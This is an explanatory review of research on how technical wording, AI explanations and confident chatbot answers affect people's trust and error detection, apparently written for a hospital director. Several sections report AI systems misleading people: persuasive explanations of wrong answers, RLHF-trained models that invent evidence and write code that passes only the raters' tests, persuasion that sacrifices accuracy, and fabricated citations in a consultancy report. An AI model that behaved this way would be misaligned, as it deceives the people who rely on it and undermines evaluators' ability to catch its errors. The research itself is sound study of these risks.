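The effects behind all these averages vary a lot. Bennett and McLaughlin calculated that the true effect in a new experiment could plausibly lie between −0.22 and 0.72 standard deviations. The average may also be too high, because researchers are more likely to publish positive results. Only one of the four unpublished studies Bennett and McLaughlin found reported a significant effect.

### Tests with AI and related technology

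To repeat the original experiment with AI, researchers would add an irrelevant sentence about machine learning, such as one giving the number of layers in a neural network, to both good and circular claims about a product. The studies described here instead tested human-like wording, genuine technical detail and the belief that an AI is helping.

In one study, people showed no clear preference for products described as if software had human qualities, a kind of wording that worries many critics of AI marketing. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, asked 954 people to choose between fictional products in eight pairs, such as two drones or two shopping assistants. In each pair, one description used human terms, such as saying that a system "knows" or "decides", and the other avoided them. Asked which product they would trust for their own use, people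 picked the one described in human terms 51% of the time. With about 5,000 choices, the researchers would probably have noticed an average difference of even a few percentage points.

Some of the descriptions used biological metaphors, such as neurons and synapses, which were this study's closest equivalent to the irrelevant neuroscience. People chose those products only 48% of the time. They chose recommendation systems and personal assistants described in human terms 56% of the time in both cases, and the preference leaned the same way when the researchers used a different kind of human wording. But the two products in a pair also did different jobs, which may have mattered far more to participants than the wording. Some wrote that they distrusted both products and picked the one that could do less damage.

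Real technical detail also had little influence on people's choices in a study of secure hardware. *You do understand that people don't trust technology?* (McCall, Carreira and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 966 people about trusted execution environments, which protect data by isolating it from the other software on a computer. Participants imagined joining a medical study or buying a smart-home device, with or without AI. They were about equally willing to do so whether the explanation was technical or plain. In one of the four scenarios, plain wording made them feel safer than technical wording did.

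In a second survey, 80.3% of those who had received information about the technology said its use made them feel their data was safe, compared with 52.3% of those who had received none. Yet their willingness to take part or buy again hardly changed. Slightly fewer of the informed participants felt safe about the staff who would handle their data (50.8%, compared with 54.4% of the others), but a difference that small could be due to chance. A few participants became suspicious because the technology's name contained the word "trusted".

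These explanations were accurate and relevant, so the study did not test the seductive allure effect. It did show that people can learn what a technology does without learning what it cannot do. In the first survey, participants answered 86.5% of questions about the technology's protections correctly, but only 71.5% of questions about its limits. While 87.2% knew that the team running the project could access the data, only 57.2% concluded that the team could steal it. The questions about limits required more inference, which may explain part of the gap. Adding a page of more technical answers did not solve the problem, and in two scenarios it made participants more likely to get a question about limits wrong.

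People can also believe that an AI has helped them when there is no AI. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, gave people 20 word puzzles and analysed the results of 255 participants. Everyone got the same puzzles in random order, but the researchers told one group to expect no assistance and another that the system would make the puzzles easier after wrong answers and harder after right ones. A third group read a more scientific story, in which a neural network used a webcam to estimate their stress and mental workload from their heart rate and facial expressions.

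People who read the simple story expected to do better than the control group, who expected no help, and rated their performance higher afterwards. The neural network story had no statistically significant effect on either rating. Both story groups were more inclined than the control group to say that the puzzles had adapted well, with average scores out of 7 of 4.30 for the simple story, 4.00 for the neural network story and 3.54 for the control group. Neither story significantly affected how many puzzles people solved.

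In a second experiment, 100 people worked both without help and with the imaginary neural network. This time they rated their performance higher when they thought the network was helping, although their error rate was again no better. The effect may have appeared because people could compare the two conditions, as it did with brain images, but the second experiment also had more statistical power.

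The experiments compared supposed AI help with no help, so they do not show that the label "AI" has a special effect. People might have responded the same way to any assistant they believed in. The weaker result for the neural network in the first experiment is not good evidence against technical language either, since the webcam may have put some people off. But the experiments give hospitals a reason to be careful with staff surveys after a trial, because radiologists may sincerely report that new software made them better at their work when their error rate has not changed.

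A plain promise may therefore influence people's view of an AI system more than technical vocabulary does. The simple story about the puzzles promised help in terms anyone could follow and raised expectations. The product descriptions in Morabito and colleagues' experiment also shaped people's first impressions. By contrast, human terms, biological metaphors and technical wording had little or no average effect on what people chose. These results come from quite different experiments, so the comparison is only suggestive. If it is right, the director should worry more about an unsupported claim of 95% accuracy than about a paragraph on network architecture.

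### Who is most open to it?

Knowledge of the subject is the best-supported protection against being persuaded by technical language. In their online study, Väth and colleagues asked 430 people, from school leavers to professors of neuroscience, to rate explanations of the 18 original phenomena. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and circular ones 0.20. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings among people with less expertise, and this effect shrank as expertise increased.

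The table compares the two influences using the coefficients of their statistical model. A value of 1 means that adding irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings as much as replacing a circular explanation with a good one. A negative value means that the neuroscience lowered ratings.

| Highest level of expertise | Participants | Effect of irrelevant neuroscience, relative to the effect of a good explanation |
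|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 37 | 1.4 |
| High school diploma | 124 | 1.0 |
| General university degree | 112 | 0.6 |
| Degree in natural sciences | 73 | 0.1 |
| PhD in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | −0.3 |
| Postdoc, lecturer or professor in neuroscience or a related field | 51 | −0.8 |

A director with a degree in law or business would belong in the third row, where adding the irrelevant sentence raised ratings a little over half as much as replacing a circular explanation with a good one. These values are rough, because the model treats each step in expertise as equally large and ratings varied widely within every group. They are also striking partly because good explanations were rated only modestly higher than circular ones. Some experienced neuroscientists gave circular explanations two or three points out of three.

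In contrast to the original experiments, Väth and colleagues found no evidence that adding neuroscience helped circular explanations more than good ones. Their classroom experiment gave a different result again. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge. The good explanation without neuroscience scored highest, followed by the good one with it, while both circular versions scored poorly. The students' scientific training may have helped them. But the experiment used only one phenomenon, and the online study found that ratings differed about as much between phenomena as between good and circular explanations. The pattern also became stable only after about 400 students, so a single year's class could easily have given a misleading result.

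The protection seems to be narrow. Earlier studies in the meta-analysis found the effect among people with introductory knowledge of neuroscience, and other research found a similar effect among scientists from other fields. A skilled surgeon or software engineer may therefore be swayed by irrelevant detail about machine learning, though none of these experiments tested that. A reflective style of thinking did not reliably protect people either. In the study by Inie and colleagues, people's knowledge of computers made no difference to their preference for human terms, but there was hardly any overall preference to begin with.

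People's existing beliefs also affect how they judge technical evidence. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, gave 150 people a newspaper article about an invented brain-scan study of whether the death penalty deters crime. Supporters of the death penalty rated the neuroscience highly when it indicated that executions deter crime and poorly when it did not, and opponents did the reverse. An experiment on abortion with 149 other people produced the same pattern. Because every participant read about neuroscience, these experiments cannot show whether it was more persuasive than another kind of evidence. They suggest that a director who already wants to buy a system will accept a technical argument that a sceptical colleague would criticise.

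## Do explanations lead people to accept wrong AI recommendations?

Explanations of an AI system's outputs are meant to help people judge those outputs, whereas Weisberg's team wrote their extra sentences to be useless. A radiologist who sees only the word "tumour" can accept it or read the scan again from the start. If the software also gives its reasons, the hope is that she will notice when they are bad and reject the recommendation. The same hope may lead a director to approve buying imperfect software, expecting staff to catch its errors.

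For that to work, an explanation must look recognisably different when the recommendation is wrong, and checking it must take less effort than doing the task without help. Suppose the software outlines the patch of a scan that it classifies as a tumour. If the patch is only a blood vessel, the radiologist can see that within seconds, so the outline helps her catch false alarms. It doesn't help her find a tumour the software has missed, because there is no outline and she would have to read the whole scan. A sentence such as "the tissue density suggests a malignant growth" may not help with either kind of error, since it would sound the same beside a healthy patch.

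Whether an explanation is worth studying depends partly on how much effort it takes. Suppose that 5% of recommendations are wrong, that each accepted error causes 100 minutes of extra work later, and that studying the explanation reveals half of the errors. Studying it then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × 100, or 2.5 minutes per case, and is worthwhile only if it takes less time than that. Rereading the whole scan might reveal 90% of the errors and save 4.5 minutes, but it isn't worthwhile if it takes ten. If the explanation reveals only 10% of the errors, studying it saves half a minute, and a busy radiologist has little reason to read it. Accepting an error without reading the explanation can therefore be a sensible use of her time, although much of the harm falls on the patient.

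### Can people tell when an explanation defends a wrong answer?

Fan and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal errors when they are written to persuade. They imagined an attacker who cannot change an AI system's answer but can control how it is explained. Each of their 205 participants saw 40 multiple-choice questions, each with an answer and an explanation from an AI. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. A language model wrote all the explanations and was told to assume that the answer was correct and persuade the reader of it. Participants rated their trust in each explanation from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

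The epiglottis keeps food out of the larynx by folding down, but one explanation supported the answer that it moves upwards. The explanation compared the epiglottis to a smart lid and cited a well-known physiology textbook. A reader who vaguely remembers that the epiglottis covers the airway would find most of this familiar and could easily miss the one wrong detail.

Fan and colleagues' trust miscalibration gap is average trust in explanations of wrong answers minus average trust in explanations of right ones. People who could always tell the two apart would produce a large negative gap, as low as −6 on this scale. A gap of zero means people trusted both equally, and a positive gap means they trusted explanations of wrong answers more.

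In the main result, participants trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones, with average ratings of 4.53 and 4.59. But this comparison covers only the roughly 65% of ratings that participants attributed to the explanation. It leaves out many people who noticed an error because they knew the subject, since they will often credit their own knowledge instead. When participants cited prior knowledge, their trust averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Across all ratings, the averages were about 4.43 and 4.81, a difference of about 0.38. People could tell wrong answers from right ones to some extent, but not nearly well enough to serve as a reliable check.

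The gap varied a great deal by subject.

| Subject | Trust when the answer was wrong | Trust when the answer was right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 | −0.08 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |
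| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |

Trust also depended on how difficult the question was. On easy questions, trust averaged 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. On the hardest questions, people trusted explanations of wrong answers 0.20 points more than explanations of right ones. The explanations seem to have exposed errors mainly on questions that people could have answered without them. The results for medicine and business would concern a hospital director, though the participants were students and online workers rather than doctors or managers.

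People with a bachelor's or master's degree trusted the explanations of wrong answers as much as people with a high school diploma did (4.38, compared with 4.37), but they put more trust in the explanations of right answers. The gap between the two ratings was therefore wider for graduates, at −0.56 for people with a bachelor's degree and −0.59 for those with a master's, compared with −0.26 for people with a high school diploma and −0.19 for those with some college education. Fan and colleagues interpret the wider gap as resistance to misleading explanations, but education was associated only with greater trust in good ones.

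Familiarity with AI did not clearly protect people either. The gap was −0.66 among people who were slightly familiar with AI and −0.35 among those who were moderately or very familiar. The groups at either end of the familiarity scale were tiny. The 38 ratings from people "not familiar at all" with AI probably came from one participant, since each person answered 40 questions, and only about five people claimed expert knowledge.

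Fan and colleagues also varied four features of the explanations: the form of reasoning (for example an analogy or a series of steps), the type of evidence, the tone and the layout. Citations and statistics generally raised trust, and a neutral tone worked better than flattery or sympathy. The combination with the largest gap, 0.91 points, used step-by-step reasoning, citations and statistics, a neutral tone and visual emphasis. But this ranking is weak evidence. There were 126 combinations and about 7,500 ratings, so a typical combination had only about 15 ratings for right answers, and chance alone could have put one of them that far ahead.

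The experiment had no condition without explanations, so it cannot show that explanations made people trust wrong answers more. Participants might have trusted those answers just as much without explanations. Participants also rated only their trust in the explanation and never had to accept or reject the answer. The results do show that explanations written to persuade revealed few errors to their readers.

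### Do explanations make people accept more errors?

Psychologists had reason to suspect that an explanation could persuade people regardless of its content. In 1978, Ellen Langer and colleagues had people ask to use a photocopier ahead of others. When the request was to copy five pages, 60% agreed if given no reason, 93% agreed if the person added "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing new, and 94% agreed if given a real reason. When the request was for twenty pages, the empty reason had no effect, and only a real one persuaded more people to agree. People apparently paid more attention to the reason when the favour was larger.

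In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people a program that recommended meals with no explanation, a real explanation or a "placebic" one, which contained no information. The placebic explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones, though with only 30 participants the researchers could easily have missed a difference.

An explanation can also contain plenty of information and still mislead. In 2020, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender. They explained it to people with legal training in terms of acceptable factors, such as whether a defendant had previously failed to appear in court. These explanations closely matched the model's outputs but hid how it produced them, and led people to trust a model they would otherwise have rejected. Participants judged a whole model rather than a single answer, so this experiment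 resembles an approval decision more closely than most experiments do.

Newer experiments use explanations written by language models. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then labelled each headline true or false, and participants could revise their rating. About half of the labels were wrong. One group saw only the labels, while the other also saw explanations by GPT-3, an early language model. This design separates the effect of the explanation from that of the label.

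Danry and colleagues report that wrong labels changed belief in headlines more than twice as much as the deceptive explanations added to them. For false headlines, wrong labels alone raised belief by 0.71 points, and deceptive explanations raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, wrong labels lowered belief by 1.72 points, and explanations lowered it by a further 0.72.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. But someone who already considers a headline true can't raise their rating much when an honest explanation agrees, while they can lower it a lot when a deceptive one disagrees. The comparison between labels with and without explanations is therefore better evidence that explanations can mislead.

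People did notice some bad reasoning. They believed false headlines 0.35 points less when a deceptive explanation did not logically support its verdict than when it did support it. For true headlines, the difference was not statistically significant. Readers can thus use an explanation to detect an error when its conclusion does not follow from its reasons, but to catch a false fact, they have to know the truth already or look it up.

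In an earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) report that even people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more after reading a deceptive explanation. The paper also contains an example of how easily educated readers can miss a mistake. It lists the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange.

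### People who do not read the explanation

Spillner and colleagues found that many people barely look at explanations. In their experiment on predicting whether students would finish university or drop out, they hid an instruction to choose the wrong option inside one explanation. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% failed this one. The AI had agreed with everyone's first answer on that task, so participants had little reason to read the explanation. Across all the tasks, when the AI agreed with people, they spent about half as long on their final decision as when it disagreed, and they changed their answer in only 0.68% of cases. An explanation is therefore unlikely to expose a mistake that the person and the AI share.

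Participants who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. How often they switched depended heavily on the format of the explanation and their experience with AI. The table shows how often people given a text explanation switched.

| Participants who saw text explanations | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
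|---|---|---|
| No experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Some experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |

The inexperienced participants followed the AI almost regardless of whether it was right. The explanations they read were several paragraphs long, and ChatGPT had written them from the model's weighting of each factor. One cited the student's good grades, but also the unemployment rate at enrolment and the mother's occupation. Readers could see what had influenced the prediction, but learned little about whether it was right. Bar charts of the same information persuaded even experienced participants to switch to a wrong answer 59.0% of the time.

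The figures of 73.3% and 36.9% are rough. Together they rest on fewer than 300 decisions, because only 74 people saw text explanations and the AI was wrong on only four of the 15 tasks. Spillner and colleagues do not report how many of the 74 had experience with AI. The comparison with people who saw no explanation is also imperfect, because the 72 participants in that group took part in an earlier round, in which the researchers had chosen the AI's suggestions by hand instead of using a trained model.

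Inexperienced participants may have benefited from the AI as much as experienced ones did, despite relying on it too much more often. Suppose that both groups were right 65.5% of the time on their own, that the AI was right 73% of the time, and that its mistakes were unrelated to theirs. In 100 cases, the AI would correct a wrong answer in about 25 and contradict a right one in about 18. With text explanations, inexperienced people would gain about 19 correct answers by switching to the AI's answer and lose about 13. Experienced people would gain about 13 and lose between six and seven. Both groups would end up with about six more correct answers than on their own. But if the AI were less accurate, the inexperienced group would lose much more than the experienced group, because it accepts nearly three-quarters of the wrong suggestions that contradict a right answer.

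### When an explanation makes checking easier

Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI when they make its errors easy to find. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported five experiments in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The AI suggested an exit and, in some conditions, also marked its route. Checking whether a marked route ran through a wall was easier than solving a large maze. In the hardest mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits than people who saw only the AI's answer. In easier mazes, which people could solve without much trouble, the marked route made little difference.

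In other versions of the task, explanations that took more effort to check did less to reduce overreliance, and people relied less on wrong answers when they could earn a larger bonus. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. On this view, overreliance is partly a choice rather than an unavoidable weakness in human thinking. Many earlier experiments may have found no benefit because their explanations didn't make the AI's answers easier to check.

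A maze is a favourable case because the marked route contains everything needed to verify the answer. A legal claim with a quotation that the reader can look up comes fairly close. But readers can't verify a prediction that a student will drop out, because the student's present record doesn't determine whether that will happen. Many of the systems that hospitals, banks and governments buy make predictions like this. Their explanations can show that a model used a forbidden or absurd factor, but not whether an individual prediction will come true.

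### When explanations help, do nothing or do harm

On average, adding an explanation to an AI's recommendation improves decisions very little. Haag (2026) conducted a meta-analysis of 27 articles in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. People who received both a recommendation and an explanation did considerably better than people with no help, by 0.52 standard deviations, but most of that benefit came from the recommendation. Adding the explanation improved accuracy by only 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). At that effect size, an average person with an explanation would outperform about 54% of those who saw the recommendation alone.

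Even this small benefit may be overestimated. It was 0.28 standard deviations in studies with a high risk of bias, but 0.05 and not statistically significant in studies with a low risk. Haag found no significant difference between explanations that show which factors mattered, those that give similar examples and those that describe what would have changed the result.

Haag measured accuracy rather than overreliance, and a small average effect on accuracy can hide larger changes in how often people accept right and wrong recommendations. In the earlier example, the software is right 80% of the time. A persuasive explanation that raises acceptance of both right and wrong recommendations by ten percentage points would add six points of accuracy, even though people would catch fewer errors. An easily checked explanation might instead cut acceptance of wrong recommendations by ten points and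 leave acceptance of right ones unchanged, which would add only two points of accuracy.

Real participants can be sceptical enough for persuasion to help them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in only 9.7%. Even the most successful group, which saw both an explanation and more detailed advice, made the right choice only 66.9% of the time, less than the 75% they would have reached by accepting all the advice. In such a case, an explanation that simply encourages acceptance is useful. It becomes harmful if the AI is less reliable on new cases than people expect, or if following bad advice does much more damage than rejecting good advice.

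Feedback may also determine whether explanations help. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed 74 studies that compared people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. When people saw explanations but never learned whether their decisions were right, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. When people had both explanations and feedback, it did 0.30 better, although the range of uncertainty included no benefit. Studies without explanations provided no evidence that feedback mattered.

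One plausible reason is that feedback lets people learn which explanations tend to accompany errors. A radiologist who later sees biopsy results might discover that the software's explanations are unreliable for patients with scarred lungs. But only ten of the 74 studies gave participants feedback, and none of those ten randomly assigned who received it, so other differences between the studies may account for the result.

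A director deciding whether to buy the software usually sees its explanations beside right answers, in a demonstration too short for any feedback. To judge whether the explanations will help radiologists catch errors, the director would need to see those the software gives when it is wrong and find out how often radiologists notice the error. If radiologists rarely notice, the explanations may still raise accuracy by persuading them to follow a good system. But the explanations would not provide the human check that made an imperfect system seem safe enough to approve.

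## Do confident and detailed AI answers mislead their readers?

Directors also read AI answers themselves, for example when they ask a chatbot to compare two suppliers or receive a consultant's report that a chatbot helped to write. These answers can sound much more certain than the model's own calculations justify. A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next words. Given a multiple-choice question, it might give answer B a probability of 60% and spread the rest over A, C and D. That 60% is the model's internal confidence in B. The model then answers B with a paragraph of reasons, and a reader who doesn't see the 60% may be 90% sure that B is right. If the model gets 60% of such questions right, its internal confidence is accurate and the reader's is 30 percentage points too high. Researchers call this difference the calibration gap.

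### How large is the gap?

Calibration error is the average difference between how confident a reader is in answers and how often those answers are right. Suppose the director reads 100 AI answers and is 90% sure of each of 50 of them and 70% sure of each of the rest. If 35 of the first 50 (70%) and 30 of the other 50 (60%) are right, the director is overconfident by 20 points on the first group and 10 points on the second. The calibration error is the average of the two, 15 points.

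A reader can be well calibrated and still unable to spot mistakes. Because 65 of the 100 answers are right, a director who was 65% sure of every answer would have no calibration error, but could not tell which 35 to reject. Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. To measure it, researchers pair right answers with wrong ones and calculate the share of pairs in which the reader was more confident in the right one, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The director who was 90% sure of some answers and 70% sure of others scores only 0.55.

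*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared three models' internal confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who read those answers. In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and its usual explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, answered multiple-choice questions ranging from high-school to professional level, while GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

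| Model | Answers that were right | Calibration error: model | Calibration error: readers | Discrimination: model | Discrimination: readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 10 points | 26 points | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 50% | 15 points | 29 points | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 14 points | 17 points | 0.78 | 0.59 |

With the two older models, readers' calibration error was 14 to 16 points larger than the model's own, mainly because readers were overconfident. With GPT-4o mini, the difference was only about two points. But with all three models, readers were barely better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The models' internal confidence helped identify likely errors, but readers could not get this information from the text.

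In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers, which matched the AI's 82% of the time. When they disagreed with it, they were right in 33% of cases and the AI was right in 39%. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the AI's answers on it.

Some of the overconfidence may come from how Steyvers and colleagues picked the questions, because they deliberately included many that the models were unsure of. GPT-4o mini was right on 63% of the selected trivia questions, compared with 85% of the full set of 5,000. A reader who expected the model's usual accuracy would look overconfident in this experiment even if the wording of the answers hadn't misled them. This objection doesn't apply to readers' poor ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which doesn't depend on how many answers are right.

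### Longer answers

In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34. A third version stated only the answer and the model's confidence in it. Each question appeared about equally often in each version, so length did not indicate whether the answer was right.

Readers had the most confidence in answers with long explanations, less in those with short ones, and the least in those with no reasons. Long explanations did not make them better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, with discrimination scores of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for no reasons. An expert might have found a mistake in the longer explanations, but most participants knew too little about the subjects, as is often true of directors. Participants did respond sensibly to phrases such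 as "I am not sure", so such wording may be a remedy.

When a person writes a long, detailed answer, its length is a fairly good sign that they know the subject, because such an answer takes knowledge and effort to write, but a language model can produce one in seconds on any subject.

### Why training can widen the gap

Developers often train chatbots on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. If raters cannot check an answer, they will tend to reward the one that convinces them.

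Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters approve 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Overall, they approve 65% of its answers. If training makes its answers more persuasive and approval of the wrong ones rises to 65%, overall approval rises to about 78%. The model then seems much better to raters, although it is still wrong half the time.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest this training as one reason for the gap. They also suggest that, even without human ratings, the most probable continuation after a model writes an answer is text that supports it.

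*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how training affected two small models that are now very old. One answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers paid 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge the answers, with three minutes for each. They also paid 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. They trained one version of the question-answering model on general ratings of chatbots and another on ratings of similar arguments.

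| Task and training | Change in answers approved | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general ratings | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In all three cases, the share of correct answers barely changed. In the reading task, the trained model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. In the programming task, it wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the few tests the students thought of. One of its programs passed every test they wrote but only 27% of the full set, while the untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set. The students were not careless, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

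The imperfect reward seems to have been the cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. The programming result is less direct evidence about human ratings, because the models there were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, which the researchers used as a stand-in for human judgement. Evaluators with more time would also have caught more errors, but a director who doesn't know enough to check an answer is in much the same position as a rushed evaluator.

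*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports similar evidence from a newer commercial model. It compared the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which were about the same size but had received different later training. When told to change people's political opinions, the newer version shifted them 3.5 points further on a 100-point scale, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI's training methods are not public, so something other than human ratings may explain the change.

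Research from 2026 still treats confidence as a weak point of language models. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that most leading models rarely decline to answer, and so make more false statements. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that poor calibration underlies many different failures, and that the problem is particularly clear in agents, which must repeatedly decide whether to act, check a result or ask for help.

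### Persuading people with many claims

The comparison of the two GPT-4o versions was part of a much larger project, later published in *Science*. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked to one of 19 models about a political issue and rated their agreement with a position before and after. Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to persuade people and gave them one of eight instructions for each conversation, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or giving facts and evidence.

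Of the eight instructions Hackenburg and colleagues tested, telling the AI to give facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the AI to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. Across the eight instructions, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

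An AI model rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But the instruction to use facts made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. With this instruction, the newer GPT-4o went from making fewer than 10 claims per conversation to more than 25, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that conversations combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions contained 22.1 claims on average. Of these, 29.7% were inaccurate, or between six and seven per conversation. The average conversation in the project contained 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate. Conversations lasted only nine minutes on average, so hardly anyone could have checked 22 claims in that time.

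The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims, rather than what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. So a reader can't conclude that an unusually persuasive answer is false, but the large number of facts in it is a poor reason to believe it.

These participants were members of the public discussing politics with a model instructed to persuade them. A director who asks a chatbot to compare suppliers has not instructed it to persuade, and has more at stake than someone filling in a survey. Political questions also often have no correct answer, so participants who changed their opinions were not necessarily making a mistake.

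*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the results of comparisons between AI and human persuaders varied widely, largely because of differences in context. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI against elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and found the AI more persuasive.

### Does the effect wear off?

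Readers can become harder for an AI to persuade after seeing it argue for wrong answers. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people took a ten-question quiz with two options per question. Some worked alone, while others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for persuading them. On about half the questions, chosen at random, the persuader had to argue for the wrong answer.

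People chose the answer Claude supported 88.6% of the time when that answer was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. For human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the humans, and used more words such as "completely" and "totally". Greater use of such words was correlated with more persuasion, even after the researchers controlled for length.

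Claude's influence shrank as the quiz went on. It started about 13 points ahead of human persuaders and lost about one point per question, which would leave it four points ahead by the tenth. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Human persuaders did not lose influence. A second experiment with another model, DeepSeek v3, showed a decline much like Claude's.

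Participants seem to have become more wary of Claude after noticing that it was wrong. After a participant had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it, compliance with Claude was 60.5%, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Better-informed participants would have had more of these experiences and might have complied less anyway, but the same comparison for human persuaders showed almost no difference. A director who has only seen a chatbot answer a few questions correctly, or who cannot recognise its mistakes, cannot learn this way.

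### Invented references in an official report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind its penalties for jobseekers who miss their obligations. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited two nonexistent books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford and an article that no one could find. It also quoted a judge, citing paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs.

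Officials had looked at the references before delivery. Emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released include a list of "initial formatting issues" from 1 July, with nine items about broken links and three about page numbers. The references to Crawford's supposed book had no links, so this kind of check would not have exposed them. When the department later checked each reference, it marked several as "Unable to find".

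The errors were found because someone who knew the field read the report. Fortune (2025) reports that Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, said he had alerted the media. A journalist then contacted the department on 22 August. Deloitte told Australia's Department of Finance in a letter that it had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department had agreed to the use of AI to analyse computer code, but complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI had caused the errors.

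The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587.11. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000, roughly 22% of a contract originally worth about A$440,000. Deloitte (2025) formally apologised in October, after maintaining that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. The department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) needed further corrections in February 2026, four months after the first corrected version appeared.

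Deloitte's name may have reassured officials as much as the fluent text did, since they had paid for expert advice and did not know that AI had completed the citations. This one case shows that correctly formatted references to works that do not exist can get through an official review, but it cannot show how often this happens.

### When is a reader's confidence deserved?

Current models are correct far more often than GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, so readers may be right to trust them. The results from Steyvers and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how accurate a model would have to be to justify its readers' confidence. Calibration error is at least as large as the difference between average confidence and average accuracy. GPT-3.5 was correct 55% of the time and its readers had a calibration error of 26 points, so their average confidence was at most 81%. The same calculation gives at most 79%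 for PaLM 2 and 80% for GPT-4o mini.

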